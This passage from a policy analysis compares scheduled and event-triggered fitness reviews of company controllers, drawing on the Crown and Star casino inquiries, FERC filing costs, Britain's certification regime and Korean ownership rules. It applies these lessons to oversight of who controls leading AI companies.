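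By then Packer and CPH had given undertakings to the New South Wales regulator that limited their role. Finkelstein thought these probably stopped them from being associates of the Melbourne casino, but that they would become associates again when the undertakings expired. He therefore recommended a law requiring CPH to cut its 37% stake to below 5% from September 2024. Anyone else would need the regulator's approval to acquire 5% or more, though other existing shareholders could keep what they had. The regulator could order anyone over the limit to dispose of shares, and the Supreme Court could enforce the order.

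During the 2018 review, a member of the public suggested a cap on individual shareholdings, but the regulator set the idea aside because it would need new legislation. Finkelstein's terms, however, invited him to propose changes to the law. A review's terms can decide its result, as they did here, because the best remedy for a controller's influence was outside the scope of the scheduled review.

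The state didn't have to force a sale, because the American private equity firm Blackstone bought Crown Resorts for A$8.9 billion in June 2022 and CPH sold its whole stake. CPH's 37% was worth about A$3.3 billion at that price, so Packer kept the value of his shares when he lost his influence over Crown.

### Was the schedule at fault?

One reply is that Victoria's regulator lacked the powers and the will to do its job, and would have failed on any timetable. There is good evidence for this, since Finkelstein put the same questions to the same company and got very different answers, although Bergin had already shown him where to look.

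Ad hoc reviews did no better than scheduled ones in Western Australia. The 2018 review noted that only Victoria and New South Wales required periodic reviews of casinos, while other parts of Australia left them to the regulator's discretion. The Drop's *Crown Unsuitable to Hold Perth Casino Gaming Licence* reports that a royal commission in Western Australia also found Crown unsuitable, and that the government accepted that the state's regulators had failed too.

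The strongest evidence comes from The Star, Sydney's older casino. A scheduled review in 2016 found its operator suitable, even though federal police had told the reviewer that junkets gave criminals several ways to bring in tainted money. The regulator gave the next review, due in 2021, to Adam Bell, a barrister who had worked on the Bergin inquiry. After press reports about The Star that October, the regulator decided to hold public hearings. Bell reported in 2022 that the company was unsuitable. Like Crown, it had disguised Chinese customers' gambling money as hotel spending.

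A scheduled review did catch The Star, once the review had a barrister, compulsory powers and public hearings. The press reports may have mattered just as much, and misconduct at Crown had made people more suspicious. But the five-year timetable at least meant a reviewer was already in place when the allegations appeared.

New South Wales had considered a more basic objection, that if a review could show an operator was unsuitable, the regulator should already know this and have started to remove the licence. On this view, a competent regulator doesn't need scheduled reviews and an incompetent one won't benefit from them. The government kept the reviews anyway, at least until after the new Sydney casino opened. The objection assumes that regulators act on what they know, and the VCGLR's handling of the China arrests suggests that they sometimes do not. A deadline could have forced it to publish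 a view. Instead it published a finding of suitability that left out the awkward part. This was arguably worse than publishing nothing, because Crown and the government could both cite the finding.

### What the reforms changed

The Victorian government accepted all of Finkelstein's findings. A Special Manager would oversee the casino for two years at Crown's expense, with access to its books and the power to direct its board. The regulator would then have 90 days to decide whether Crown had become suitable. Under Finkelstein's plan, Crown would lose its licence if the regulator missed that deadline or was not "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable. This is the opposite of a presumption of renewal. Delay, which could benefit Crown in 2018, could now lead to the loss of its licence.

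The VGCCC, which handles only gambling, replaced the old regulator in January 2022. The maximum fine rose from A$1 million to A$100 million for each disciplinary matter. In 2022 the VGCCC fined Crown A$80 million over the hotel payments and a total of A$120 million over its treatment of problem gamblers. In March 2024, after the Special Manager reported, the VGCCC decided that Crown Melbourne was suitable again.

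The Star has been harder to fix. New South Wales fined it A$100 million in 2022, suspended its licence and installed a manager, but let the casino stay open. Bell held a second inquiry in 2024 and found that the company was still unsuitable after well over a year under the manager's supervision.

These results suggest that close supervision with a credible threat can change a company, though not reliably. They are weaker evidence on whether scheduled reviews have become better at finding misconduct, because both companies' misconduct was already known by then. Finkelstein recommended postponing Crown's next scheduled review by at least three years. He also wanted the regulator to be able to make a casino follow the recommendations of such a review. In 2018 it could only ask Crown to do so.

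## What does each method cost, and is it cheaper to combine them?

The inquiries that exposed Crown and The Star used compulsory powers, public hearings and months of lawyers' time. No government is likely to pay for that every two years for every company it oversees, so it has to choose where to focus. American electricity sellers are a good guide to the costs because they must file both on a fixed schedule and after certain events, and their regulator publishes an estimate of what each filing costs them.

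### How electricity sellers report

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales, meaning sales of electricity to companies that will resell it. To charge market prices instead of cost-based ones, a seller must show that it and its affiliates lack market power, which is the ability to raise prices by, for example, holding back supply, or that safeguards stop it from using that power. According to FERC staff, the permission never expires, but the seller has to keep filing, and the commission can revoke the permission if the seller stops. If the concern is market power, the commission has to open a case and bear the burden of proof, which is close to a presumption of renewal.

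Larger sellers must also file a study with FERC every three years. It must describe the seller's affiliates and list the power stations, long-term contracts and transmission lines that the group controls. The seller then runs two tests for each region. It fails the first if the region could not meet peak demand without the seller's power, and the second if its market share is 20% or more in any season. FERC presumes that a seller that fails either test has market power. The seller can try to rebut this with a more detailed study, but if that fails, it normally has to go back to charging prices based on its costs.

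Regulators use these filings to check whether an owner has too much market power, and an owner with 30% of the region's market would fail. The check doesn't cover honesty, so a convicted fraudster with two small power stations would pass. The costs below are therefore evidence of what it costs to track who owns and controls what. Judging whether a person is honest would cost more.

### Why sellers can't save changes for the next study

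When FERC first let companies charge market prices, it had traditional utilities file a study every three years, while power marketers, which trade electricity, had to report changes promptly. Later it let sellers choose to wait and report any changes with their next study. Under that option, a seller that bought a power station just after filing a study could wait almost three years to report it.

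FERC's *Reporting Requirement for Changes in Status for Public Utilities* (2005) removed that option. FERC reasoned that sellers had become more numerous and varied, companies were reorganising quickly, and utilities increasingly hired other firms to run parts of their business, so three-year-old information about who controlled which power stations was no longer good enough. The Californian utility PG&E asked for an exemption for companies like itself. FERC refused because a large exempt utility could gain market power while its customers had little or no protection until the next study.

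The rule gave sellers 30 days to report a change. Several companies wanted to report quarterly, and one wanted six months, but FERC thought that was too slow. FERC also made clear that control counts as well as ownership, because a company with a contract to run someone else's power station can withhold supply just as effectively as the owner.

FERC limited the cost of filing notices in two ways. Sellers did not have to report extra generation until it added up to 100 megawatts, so a company that bought three 40-megawatt plants would report only after the third. The commission could ignore smaller purchases because the three-year study would include them anyway. Sellers also had to send only a letter describing the change and explaining whether it mattered. The US Department of Justice had warned against demanding a full competition analysis for every deal, and FERC agreed, but kept the right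 to ask for one.

Sellers still complained that the list of reportable events was vague. A trade group for rural electricity cooperatives pointed out that a seller that guessed wrong about what to report could owe refunds or lose its permission. FERC refused to set a bright-line rule because it wanted room to deal with unforeseen changes. That flexibility raises companies' costs, because a cautious lawyer will report anything doubtful.

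FERC agreed that sellers need to report only changes within their own knowledge and control, so a seller doesn't have to file because a competitor closed a plant. The same concession would be a mistake for AI companies. If a similar rule put the duty on Ana personally, she would have nothing to report when Ben left, because his departure was outside her control. The duty should fall on the company, which knows when a founder leaves and can recalculate the votes.

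### Small sellers and the shared database

FERC exempts small sellers from the three-year study. A seller qualifies in a region if it and its affiliates have no more than 500 megawatts of generation there, and if it does not own significant transmission lines or belong to the same group as a local utility or transmission owner. Small sellers still have to report changes in status, and FERC can demand a study from any seller at any time, which is a form of ad hoc reopening.

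The exemption makes sense because a small seller can rarely affect prices. Size is a worse guide for AI companies, since a lab with few customers could still have a dangerous model. New York's law has this weakness because it sets its threshold partly by revenue.

Under FERC's *Data Collection for Analytics and Surveillance and Market-Based Rate Purposes* (2019), sellers enter their ownership information in a shared database and update it by the 15th of the month after any change. Each seller names the company or person at the top of its ownership chain, and the database uses that name to link the seller to its sister companies. Sellers therefore no longer have to submit organisation charts or list the assets of affiliates already in the database. FERC replaced the phrase "ultimate affiliate owner" in its draft with "ultimate upstream affiliate" because whoever is at the top may have control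 without ownership.

Because the database is never much more than a month out of date, FERC could relax the deadline for the longer notices from 30 days to once a quarter. However, the energy company NextEra expected uploading and checking the data to be a significant burden at first, and new applicants did not have to use the database until February 2022.

### What the filings cost

FERC's latest estimate, published in the Federal Register (2026) in May, is that sellers spend 94,627 hours a year on all these filings, at a cost of $9,084,192.

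| Filing | Number a year | Hours each | Cost each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 350 | 135 | $12,960 | $4,536,000 |
| Three-year study | 142 | 133 | $12,790 | $1,816,224 |
| Change-in-status notice | 355 | 49 | $4,704 | $1,669,920 |
| Database update | 2,833 | 2.4 or 4.1 | $234 or $394 | $1,062,048 |
| Total | 3,680 | | | $9,084,192 |

(The notice misprints the yearly cost of change-in-status notices as $1,699,920. The figure in the table is 355 × $4,704, and it fits the total.)

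Half the money goes to vetting new sellers. Among the continuing filings, a study costs 2.7 times as much as a change-in-status notice, but it is due only once every three years, so it averages about $4,260 a year. A large seller that reports one change a year therefore spends slightly more on event-triggered notices than on scheduled studies.

Notices also take longer to prepare than they used to. In 2005 FERC expected the letter to take six hours on average and thought most would take much less, although the Department of Justice doubted it. The 2026 estimate of 49 hours is for the list of assets that goes with a notice. A notice that starts as a short letter can easily grow into a small study, so a government that wants notices to be quick to prepare would have to keep cutting back what they require.

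The exemption for small sellers saves a lot of money. If 2,500 sellers each had to file a study every three years at the current price, the studies alone would cost about $10.7 million a year, more than the whole system costs now. This is an upper estimate, since a small seller's study would probably be simpler.

These figures cover only the sellers' costs, with their staff time valued at $96 an hour. They leave out the time FERC's staff spend reading the filings.

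### Britain's yearly certificates

Britain uses something closer to a test of character. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, banks and other financial firms must certify each year that employees whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit and proper. The employer, not the regulator, makes the judgement. About 139,000 people held certificates in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime*.

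The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, estimates that the whole regime costs them £434.5 million a year. It expects its latest proposals to cut this by about 53%, with £133 million of the saving coming from ending certification, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The £133 million is roughly £960 for each certified person. The yearly checks probably cost somewhat more than this, because firms would still have to do some checking if certification ended.

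In July 2025 the UK government proposed removing certification from the statute, and listed annual recertification among the features that "drive cost with limited benefits". A significant majority of the 58 responses agreed. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of individual assessments a year that took up the time of personnel departments, compliance officers and line managers. Several said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority argued that certification made people below the top level feel accountable, and feared that standards would slip in smaller firms without it. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, confirmed the removal would go ahead.

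In 2025 the FCA had also proposed smaller changes that did not need a new law, and it adopted them largely unchanged. One ends duplicate certificates for people with overlapping roles, which should cut the number of certified roles by about 15%, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). The bill to repeal the statutory requirement reached Parliament in May 2026. On October 22 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed to scrap certification altogether once the bill passes. Firms have until January 22, 2027 to comment. The yearly checks remain compulsory until the change takes effect, which the regulators expect in the second half of 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026).

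Event-triggered checks would remain, because the FCA's existing rules require firms to assess a person's honesty and competence on appointment and whenever there is reason to do so (National Law Review, *SM&CR Phase 2*, 2026). Britain is therefore about to replace scheduled reviews with event-triggered ones for most of these employees. Korea had already exempted financial holding companies from one set of periodic reviews in 2025.

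The case against yearly certificates is weaker when applied to AI controllers. Many of the responses came from the firms that pay for the checks, which have less reason to notice the benefits to everyone else. Checking the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies would also be a much smaller task than checking 139,000 employees. British regulators are keeping the most careful checks for the most powerful jobs. They would still approve chairs, chief executives and finance chiefs before appointment, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). They would also keep approving chief operations officers, partly because of the risks from frontier AI systems and cyber incidents.

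But the word "formality" should worry anyone designing a yearly review, because people who have to make the same judgement about the same person every year will probably stop thinking about it. If an AI company had to certify its own controller, its managers would also face the conflict of interest that Korean managers face when they must report an unfit owner.

### The sums for ten AI companies

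Suppose a government oversees ten AI companies and every full review costs the same. Reviewing each company every two years means five reviews a year. Event triggers are cheaper only if they lead to fewer than five reviews a year.

A trigger for every new director would fail this test. OpenAI's Foundation appointed three directors between July and September 2026. If each of the ten companies appointed two a year, the regulator would have 20 reviews a year, four times as many as under the schedule.

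A shorter list, covering only changes in who controls the company, would require fewer reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together had at least four events in the three years to November 2026 that would probably count: the replacement of OpenAI's board, its restructuring, the charter that came with SpaceX's listing and the founders' share at Anthropic. At that rate, one event per company every two and a quarter years, ten companies would need about 4.4 reviews a year, only slightly fewer than the five on a schedule. Most companies have fewer such events, however. If the other seven had one every six years, the total for all ten would fall to 2.5 reviews a year.

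The comparison changes if responding to an event costs the regulator less than a scheduled review. If a response costs a fraction *r* of a full review, and the alternative is a review every *T* years, triggers are cheaper as long as each company sets off fewer than 1 ÷ (*r* × *T*) a year. With a two-year cycle, that limit is 0.5 a year if the two cost the same (*r* = 1). At FERC's prices, a notice costs 37% as much as a study, which raises the limit to about 1.4. A regulator could therefore afford a fairly long list of events if most of them led only to a short filing and a brief check.

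The next table uses FERC's estimates of 133 hours for a full review and four hours for a short filing. A review of a person's character would take much longer than 133 hours, so the table is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Rule for ten companies | Full reviews a year | Short filings a year | Companies' hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every two years | 5 | 0 | 665 |
| Review after every new director (two a year each) | 20 | 0 | 2,660 |
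| Review after a change in who controls the company | 2.5 | 0 | 333 |
| The same, plus a yearly signed statement | 2.5 | 10 | 373 |
| The same, plus a review if five years pass without one | 3.5 | 10 | 506 |

Combining both methods, as in the last row, still costs less than the two-year cycle. This depends on restarting the five-year clock after each triggered review. A company that has just had a full review after a change of control then won't face another for five years unless something else happens. If events come at random, that makes about 3.5 reviews a year. Without the restart, there would be 4.5, the 2.5 triggered by events plus two scheduled ones.

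The combination also finds changes sooner than the two-year cycle does. If triggers catch 80% of changes, the earlier formula gives an average wait half as long.

Even the highest cost in the table is trivial for companies of this size, since 2,660 hours at FERC's rate come to about $255,000. The regulator's staff time is likely to be the tighter limit, as Delaware's long review of OpenAI's restructuring suggests. A small office that can do five careful reviews a year but has to do 20 will end up spot-checking the companies' answers, as Victoria's regulator did with Crown.

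One practical advantage of a schedule is that an office can plan for it. FERC spreads its studies over three years by taking the regions in turn. Triggering events bunch together, as they did in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic both listed within six months. An office that expects 2.5 triggered reviews a year would get five or more in about one year in nine, even if the events were unrelated. In practice they are often related, since a good market for listings attracts several companies at once. In a combined system, the regulator should have the power to postpone scheduled reviews in a busy year.

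### Cheaper ways to keep watch

A yearly signed statement costs far less than a review. Each company would answer the four questions, given in the earlier discussion of triggers, about who controls it. If nothing had changed, this might take a few hours, about as long as one of FERC's database updates. New York could collect the same answers with the ownership statements it will require every two years.

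The statement would probably be less of a formality than Britain's certificates, because it would contain facts that a regulator can compare with the charter and the trust agreement. A certificate gives an employer's opinion that someone is fit and proper, which is hard to prove wrong. The statement would also make a failure to report harder to excuse. A company can say that its lawyers overlooked an event, but that excuse is much weaker if a director then signs a false statement, and the regulator can penalise the director as well as the company.

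Adding a yearly statement could considerably shorten the time it takes to detect changes. Suppose triggers catch 80% of changes immediately, the statement reveals half of the rest, and a full review every five years finds the remainder. The average wait is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.6 months, compared with six months without the statement. Deliberately hidden changes would still go undetected until the full review, which might miss them too.

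A company could also publish a governance map showing who inside it can stop a model's training or release and who outside it checks the decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose this as a first step that one company could take alone, before any contract or law. An adequate answer would give a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or an admission that nobody has. They argue that going first should do a company little harm, because the map reveals nothing about what its models can do.

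Their questions are about stopping AI systems, but the same standard would improve a map of corporate control. OpenAI's entry for removing the chief executive, for example, would include the directors' names, the date the current rules began, the number of votes needed, and the outcome of the board's 2023 attempt to use the power. That is more informative than stating only that the board appoints the chief executive. Listed companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic have already put most of the legal facts in their prospectuses, so a map would cost them very little.

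British financial firms already keep similar records. They must document which senior manager is responsible for what, and the larger ones must also draw up a map of the whole firm. In October, according to Katten, regulators proposed that firms keep these documents up to date but stop sending in each revision. The regulators evidently found that collecting every version was not worth the effort. A published map has more potential readers, and people inside an AI company may be the first to notice that its map is wrong.

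A company that publishes its map voluntarily faces no penalty for leaving something out, so the map's accuracy depends on the company's willingness to correct it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication alone is not enough, and expect contracts and laws to follow. If a government made the map compulsory, the yearly statement could be a signature confirming that the map was still accurate. A full review would then be necessary only when the map changed in a way that mattered, or when five years had passed since the last one.

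## What does repeated review do to investors?

FERC's estimates leave out the effect of a review on a company's share price, which may matter far more than the paperwork. Suppose investors think a controller has a 2% chance of failing each review, and that failure would cut the company's value by 30%. If *f* is the chance of failing, *L* the share of value lost, *r* the yearly discount rate and *T* the number of years between reviews, this risk lowers the company's value today by a fraction equal to *fL* ÷ ((1 + *r*)ᵀ − (1 − *f*)). At a discount rate of 8%, the reduction is about 3.2% with reviews every two years and 1.2% with reviews every five. For a company worth $1 trillion, the five-year cycle would lower its value by about $12 billion.

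These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that a controller is equally likely to fail each review, however long the gap between reviews. If a controller is more likely to do something disqualifying in five years than in two, the difference between the cycles shrinks. Shareholders may gain when a regulator removes someone who is looting their company. The waste comes from failing sound controllers and from years of uncertainty about whether a controller will fail.

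### Who bears the uncertainty

Investors in a reviewed company have to guess whether the controller will keep her approval. She bears much of this risk, but so do people who invested because of her and banks whose loans come due after the next review.

Investors also have to guess what happens to a controlling shareholder's shares if she fails a review. She may lose her votes or the premium a buyer would pay for control. Minority shareholders suffer too, because buyers who know that a large holder must sell by a deadline can wait for a lower price. These shareholders did nothing wrong, and most of them never had the power to remove her.

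A third uncertainty is whether a planned deal counts as a trigger. The buyer, the company that needs the money, and any investors who have agreed to join the same funding round may all have to wait while lawyers argue about the definition.

### K-Bank's missing capital

KT, a mobile carrier, led the launch of K-Bank, South Korea's first internet-only bank. Korean law lets a technology company own up to 34% of the voting shares in such a bank, but it can go above 10% only if it has had no fine in the past five years under competition law or certain other laws. KT held 10% and wanted 34% so that it could invest more. In 2019 the FSC, the financial regulator, suspended its review of KT because of an antitrust investigation, according to Mobile World Live.

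K-Bank had hoped to raise about 592 billion won by selling new shares, but its other shareholders were reluctant to buy them. "We halted the lending business in April because we did not have enough capital," a K-Bank official told Lee (2019), in *k bank upbeat about turnaround*. KT was then counting on an amendment that would drop the antitrust bar, but it had failed to pass by April 2020. The bank's core capital ratio had fallen to 10.88%, just above the 10.5% that regulators recommended, as Kwon reported in *'Idle Operation' K Bank Decides on 600 Billion Won Capital Increase*. K-Bank lost 100.8 billion won in 2019, up from 79.7 billion the year before.

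KT broke the deadlock by selling its 10% stake to BC Card, a payments company whose largest shareholder was KT. In July 2020 the FSC approved BC Card to hold 34%, and BC Card put 195 billion won into a share issue of about 400 billion, according to Cho's *K-Bank Changes Ownership, Accelerates Normalization*. K-Bank resumed new lending after more than a year. If the FSC had traced BC Card's ownership upwards, as it does for insurers under Article 32, it would have reached KT. KT's group still ended up leading the bank, after a year in which the bank went without the capital it needed.

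KakaoBank, the second internet-only bank, was subject to the same law as K-Bank. The FSC approved the messaging company Kakao to own 34% of it in July 2019. By the end of March 2020, KakaoBank had assets of 23.4 trillion won, while K-Bank had between 2 and 3 trillion. The rules explain only part of this gap, because KakaoBank had Korea's biggest messaging app behind it and K-Bank was losing money before the FSC suspended its review of KT. K-Bank's own funding is better evidence of the rules' effect. In 2021, once its ownership was settled, it raised 1.25 trillion won and more than doubled its paid-in capital, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Raises 1.25 Trillion KRW in Capital Increase*.

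Nobody seems to have measured how the length of an owner's approval generally affects investment in companies like these. But K-Bank's experience is a warning for AI companies, which need new capital much more often than most banks do. A rule that stops the main backer from investing can leave a company short of capital if its other shareholders cannot or will not make up the difference.

### Kakao's long wait

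Kakao later risked having to sell most of its stake in KakaoBank. In 2023 it fought the music company Hybe for control of SM Entertainment, a K-pop agency. Prosecutors accused Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, of having SM shares bought in bulk to push their price above Hybe's offer, and also charged the company. If a court had fined the company, Kakao could have had to sell its shares in KakaoBank above 10% within six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Breaks Free from Legal Risks*. Kakao held 27.16%, so it would have had to sell almost two-thirds of its stake.

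In May 2023, before any verdict, the FSC suspended its review of KakaoBank's applications for new data licences. One licence would have let the bank collect customers' financial records from other institutions to help it judge borrowers. Six months later the FSC reviewed the suspension and kept it because it could not rule out a fine. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Decides to Continue Suspension of Approval Reviews* noted that the suspension could in theory last until a Supreme Court ruling.

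KakaoBank also shelved larger plans. In 2022 it raised the idea of issuing credit cards, and in 2023 it started hiring for the business, but it stopped after prosecutors detained and indicted Kim in 2024. On the bank's third-quarter results call in 2026, the finance chief was still waiting for the trial to end before pursuing cards and securities, according to Segye Ilbo's *사법 리스크 벗은 '카뱅'* (2026).

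A court acquitted Kim and the company in October 2025, and the Seoul High Court upheld the acquittals in November 2026. The verdict became final when prosecutors decided on November 27 not to appeal, The Korea Times' *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal* (2026) reported. Kakao keeps its stake. KakaoBank faced the question for more than three and a half years, and no court found that its owner had done anything disqualifying.

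Kakao's shares closed 5.95% higher on the day of the first acquittal, according to ZDNet Korea's *사법리스크 벗은 카카오* (2025). Only part of that rise can be attributed to the bank, because the verdict also cleared the founder personally and investors expected it to speed up Kakao's AI business. The rise was also in the parent company's shares, whereas KakaoBank's other shareholders, who own almost 73% of the bank, bore most of the cost of its delayed plans. Prosecutors had not accused the bank of anything.

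### Hana's dormant case

Four affiliates of Hana Financial Group, including Hana Bank and Hana Card, applied for the same kind of data licence that KakaoBank later wanted. The FSC suspended their applications because their parent company faced criminal proceedings connected with a 2017 political scandal. When it lifted the suspension on March 31, 2021, nothing had happened in the case for four years and one month, and the FSC accepted that nobody could reasonably predict when it would end, according to Seong, in *Kakao Pay MyData Business Ultimately Stumbles Over 'Major Shareholder Eligibility'*.

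The FSC said it would attach conditions to any licence, in case facts emerged later that disqualified the parent. The affiliates received full licences that July. But the FSC kept the applications of Kyongnam Bank and Samsung Card on hold because the cases against their owners were still active. A company therefore did better if prosecutors had neglected its owner's case than if they were pursuing it, whether or not the owner was guilty.

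The FSC promised a "market-friendly" reform of these suspensions, according to Lee's *Hana Bank, Card, etc. MyData Permission Review Suspension Lifted*. Two years later it suspended KakaoBank's applications for much the same reason.

### The property objection

Owners also argue that a government has no right to take control away from someone who acquired it lawfully. Korea is having this argument over cryptocurrency exchanges. On November 24, 2026, its Financial Services Commission (FSC) published a draft law that would limit any shareholder to 20% of an exchange. Financial institutions and certain others could hold up to 34% with the FSC's approval. Existing exchanges would have three years to comply, and smaller ones could get three more. The FSC says exchanges have become important to the financial system and need to be neutral and publicly accountable, citing their more than 10 million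 accounts (Choi, 2026, *Korea proposes 20% ownership cap for crypto exchanges*).

The National Assembly Research Service, which advises legislators, had already warned in March that such a cap could be unconstitutional. It mainly objected that laws that change completed legal relationships and deprive people of rights after the fact are "in principle not permissible", according to The Financial News' *Pushing for a 20% Cap on Exchange Ownership Stakes* (2026). It thought forcing owners to sell lawful holdings would probably need an exceptional justification, such as a grave public interest. The FSC had cited the ownership limits on alternative trading systems, which are private share-trading venues. The Research Service answered that those limits existed before anyone invested, whereas the exchanges' founders had built their businesses without them.

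The November draft would not force owners to sell. Shares above the limit would lose their voting rights, and the FSC could issue corrective orders. An FSC official also said companies would have to fix a violation before moving into other businesses or obtaining further approvals, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's crypto exchanges face ownership shake-up under new Digital Asset Basic Act*. KakaoBank faced the same kind of pressure, and an owner may eventually find it cheaper to sell.

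Selling would not be easy. Kim Hyo-bong, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argues that hardly anyone could raise trillions of won for a stake in a large exchange. He also expects few buyers for non-controlling shares in a small, loss-making exchange, according to 아시아투데이's *'거래소 지분 제한' 20%·예외 34%*. The problem would be worse at an AI company worth a trillion dollars. A 10% block would cost about $100 billion, and some of the few buyers who could afford it would be rivals.

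Three of the four witnesses at the National Assembly's first hearing on the bill, on December 3, opposed the cap (Newsway, *디지털자산법 첫 공청회서 '우회 입법' 지적*, 2026). They worried about mergers and founders' ability to cash out. The bill may change, since legislators have introduced more than a dozen competing versions.

This objection is stronger against a cap than against a review, because a cap takes votes from owners who have behaved well. Some opponents of the cap prefer reviews. Kim Myung-sik, a law professor at Chosun University, told a seminar of the Korean Constitutional Law Association that the government should first consider stricter fitness tests for large shareholders, according to ZDNet Korea's *이영진 전 헌법재판관 "가상자산 거래소 지분제한, 민주적 기본질서에 반해"* (2026). But the objection also applies to a review that ends in a forced sale if the law is newer than the owner's stake, as any law on AI controllers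 would be for nearly everyone it covered.

### Known dates against vague words

When reviews follow a schedule, investors know when the controller's approval will next be in question. A lender can have its loan repaid before the next review, and a company can sell shares just after one. The drawback is that every review puts the approval in doubt, even if the controller has done nothing to prompt it. A presumption of renewal greatly reduces that doubt.

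Kakao's case suggests that known review dates help investors less than they seem to. The law was clear about what would disqualify Kakao and how much it would have to sell. Investors could therefore work out the possible loss to within a fraction of a percentage point, but not when it might happen, because that depended on prosecutors and judges rather than the regulator's calendar.

Event triggers are easier on an investor who doesn't trade, because she can go decades without a review. But someone else's actions can still trigger one, as Ben's departure did for Ana. In 2024 Hyundai Motor Group became KT's largest shareholder because the National Pension Service, which had held more, sold some of its shares. The science ministry then had to examine the change, and it found no harm to the public interest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT's Largest Shareholder Shifts from National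 Pension Service to Hyundai Motor*. A large passive investor would therefore have to watch other shareholders' trades.

The bigger problem with triggers is their wording. Naver Financial, the payments arm of the internet company Naver, is trying to acquire all of Dunamu, which runs the crypto exchange Upbit, through a share swap. Its ownership limit would then be 20% or 34%, depending on whether a registered electronic payments company counts as a financial institution. A Dunamu representative said the law was not clear on this (윤 and 성, 2026, *거래소 대주주 지분 20% 제한*).

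The parties are going ahead, partly because of the three-year grace period, but they may redesign the deal to fit the rule. Naver would own only 17% of Naver Financial but control 46.5% of its votes, because Dunamu's two leading shareholders would delegate theirs. Lee Jun-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, suggests the companies could merge into one legal entity and change how many votes are delegated. That could satisfy the cap, since the entity's shareholders would each own between 10% and 19.5%.

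"Financial institution" is fairly precise compared with "material change", which appears in New York's disclosure law for AI companies. A company about to raise several billion dollars can't easily tell whether a new investor's right to attend board meetings is material. It can report everything, as cautious sellers regulated by FERC tend to do, delay the deal, or risk not reporting. For investors, a short and precise list of triggers is probably the cheapest rule, but a vague list could easily cost them more than periodic recertification with a presumption of renewal.

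### Making the rules more predictable

An advance ruling is a regulator's binding answer, given before a deal, on whether the deal needs a review. Before agreeing to the swap, Naver could have asked which limit applied to it. For AI companies, the regulator might have 30 days to reply. The answer would be binding only if the company had disclosed all the material facts. Publishing the rulings without names would save other companies from asking the same question. Cautious lawyers might still ask about every deal, so a small office would need to charge a fee or refuse questions that the published rulings already answer.

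A safe harbour removes some of those questions by listing situations that do not lead to a review. Korea's 10% line has worked as one. Mirae Asset Daewoo, a large shareholder in Naver Financial, agreed to convert some of its ordinary shares into non-voting preferred shares after prosecutors brought a case against it. This cut its voting stake to 9.5% without reducing the money it had invested. The regulators accepted the change, and Naver Financial could go ahead with its data licence.

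Kakao Pay, a payments company in the Kakao group, could not use the same safe harbour. Alipay of China owned 43.9% of it, and the FSC wanted to know whether Chinese authorities had penalised Alipay. Kakao Pay had to suspend an asset management service for five months before it got its licence in July 2021, according to Sung's *Kakao Pay Obtains Full MyData License*. A safe harbour is of little use to a company whose large shareholder won't or can't reduce its stake.

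For AI companies, a safe harbour could cover investors who hold less than 10% of the votes, cannot appoint directors and have no voting agreement with anyone else. Converting non-voting shares back into voting ones would have to trigger a review, or an investor could switch to non-voting shares during a review and switch back afterwards. The law could also let a controller under review keep buying non-voting shares. That might have eased K-Bank's capital shortage, because the 10% limit on KT applied to voting shares, though KT presumably wanted control in return for its money.

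Time limits on reviews protect investors only if the regulator cannot suspend them indefinitely. In January 2025 the private equity firm KCGI applied for approval to buy Hanyang Securities. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Halts KCGI's 'Hanyang Securities Acquisition'* reported that the FSC halted its review in April because the tax authorities had begun to investigate KCGI. Binance waited more than two years for Korea to clear its purchase of the exchange GOPAX, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Purchase of GOPAX Cleared After Two Years of Review* (2025).

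Britain approves a deal automatically if the regulator misses its deadline. This suits investors, but at an AI company it could give control to a dangerous buyer because the regulator was short of staff. Temporary approval on stated conditions, as the FSC planned for Hana's affiliates, seems a better compromise, because the deal can go ahead and investors know which finding would reopen it.

### Suspending votes before forcing sales

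A regulator can reverse a suspension of voting rights, but not a forced sale. If the FSC had made Kakao sell its shares when prosecutors charged it, the later acquittal would not have restored its stake. Suspending votes also avoids much of the property objection, because the owner keeps the shares and any dividends, and it spares other shareholders the effects of a hurried sale.

Losing votes doesn't always end an investor's control. Under the Korean draft, an investor would lose any votes above 20% of all shares, but the remaining votes may still be a majority of those that can be cast. The last column of the table assumes that every other shareholder can vote in full.

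| Exchange | Largest shareholder | Stake | Votes lost, in percentage points | Share of remaining votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | Song Chi-hyung | 25.51% | 5.51 | 21% |
| Coinone | Cha Myung-hun | 30.36% | 10.36 | 22% |
| GOPAX | Binance | 67.45% | 47.45 | 38% |
| Bithumb | Bithumb Holdings | 73.56% | 53.56 | 43% |
| Digital X | Mirae Asset Consulting | 97.15% | 77.15 | 88% |

Under a voting limit, Binance and Bithumb Holdings would lose their majorities, but Mirae Asset Consulting would keep control of Digital X because it has so few other shareholders. Sangsangin owned all of its two savings banks, so a limit would have changed nothing there, which helps explain why the savings bank law allows forced sales. Elon Musk would also keep his majority at SpaceX. He has about 84% of the votes, and if a government limited him to 20% of the total, he would still have around 56% of those that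 remained.

Anthropic's rule for a deadlock among its founders suggests a better way to handle suspended votes. If Musk's votes above 20% were cast in proportion to everyone else's, the other shareholders would in effect control 80% of the vote. At Digital X, however, that would let people who own less than 3% of the company run it, so a regulator might prefer to give the suspended votes to an independent trustee.

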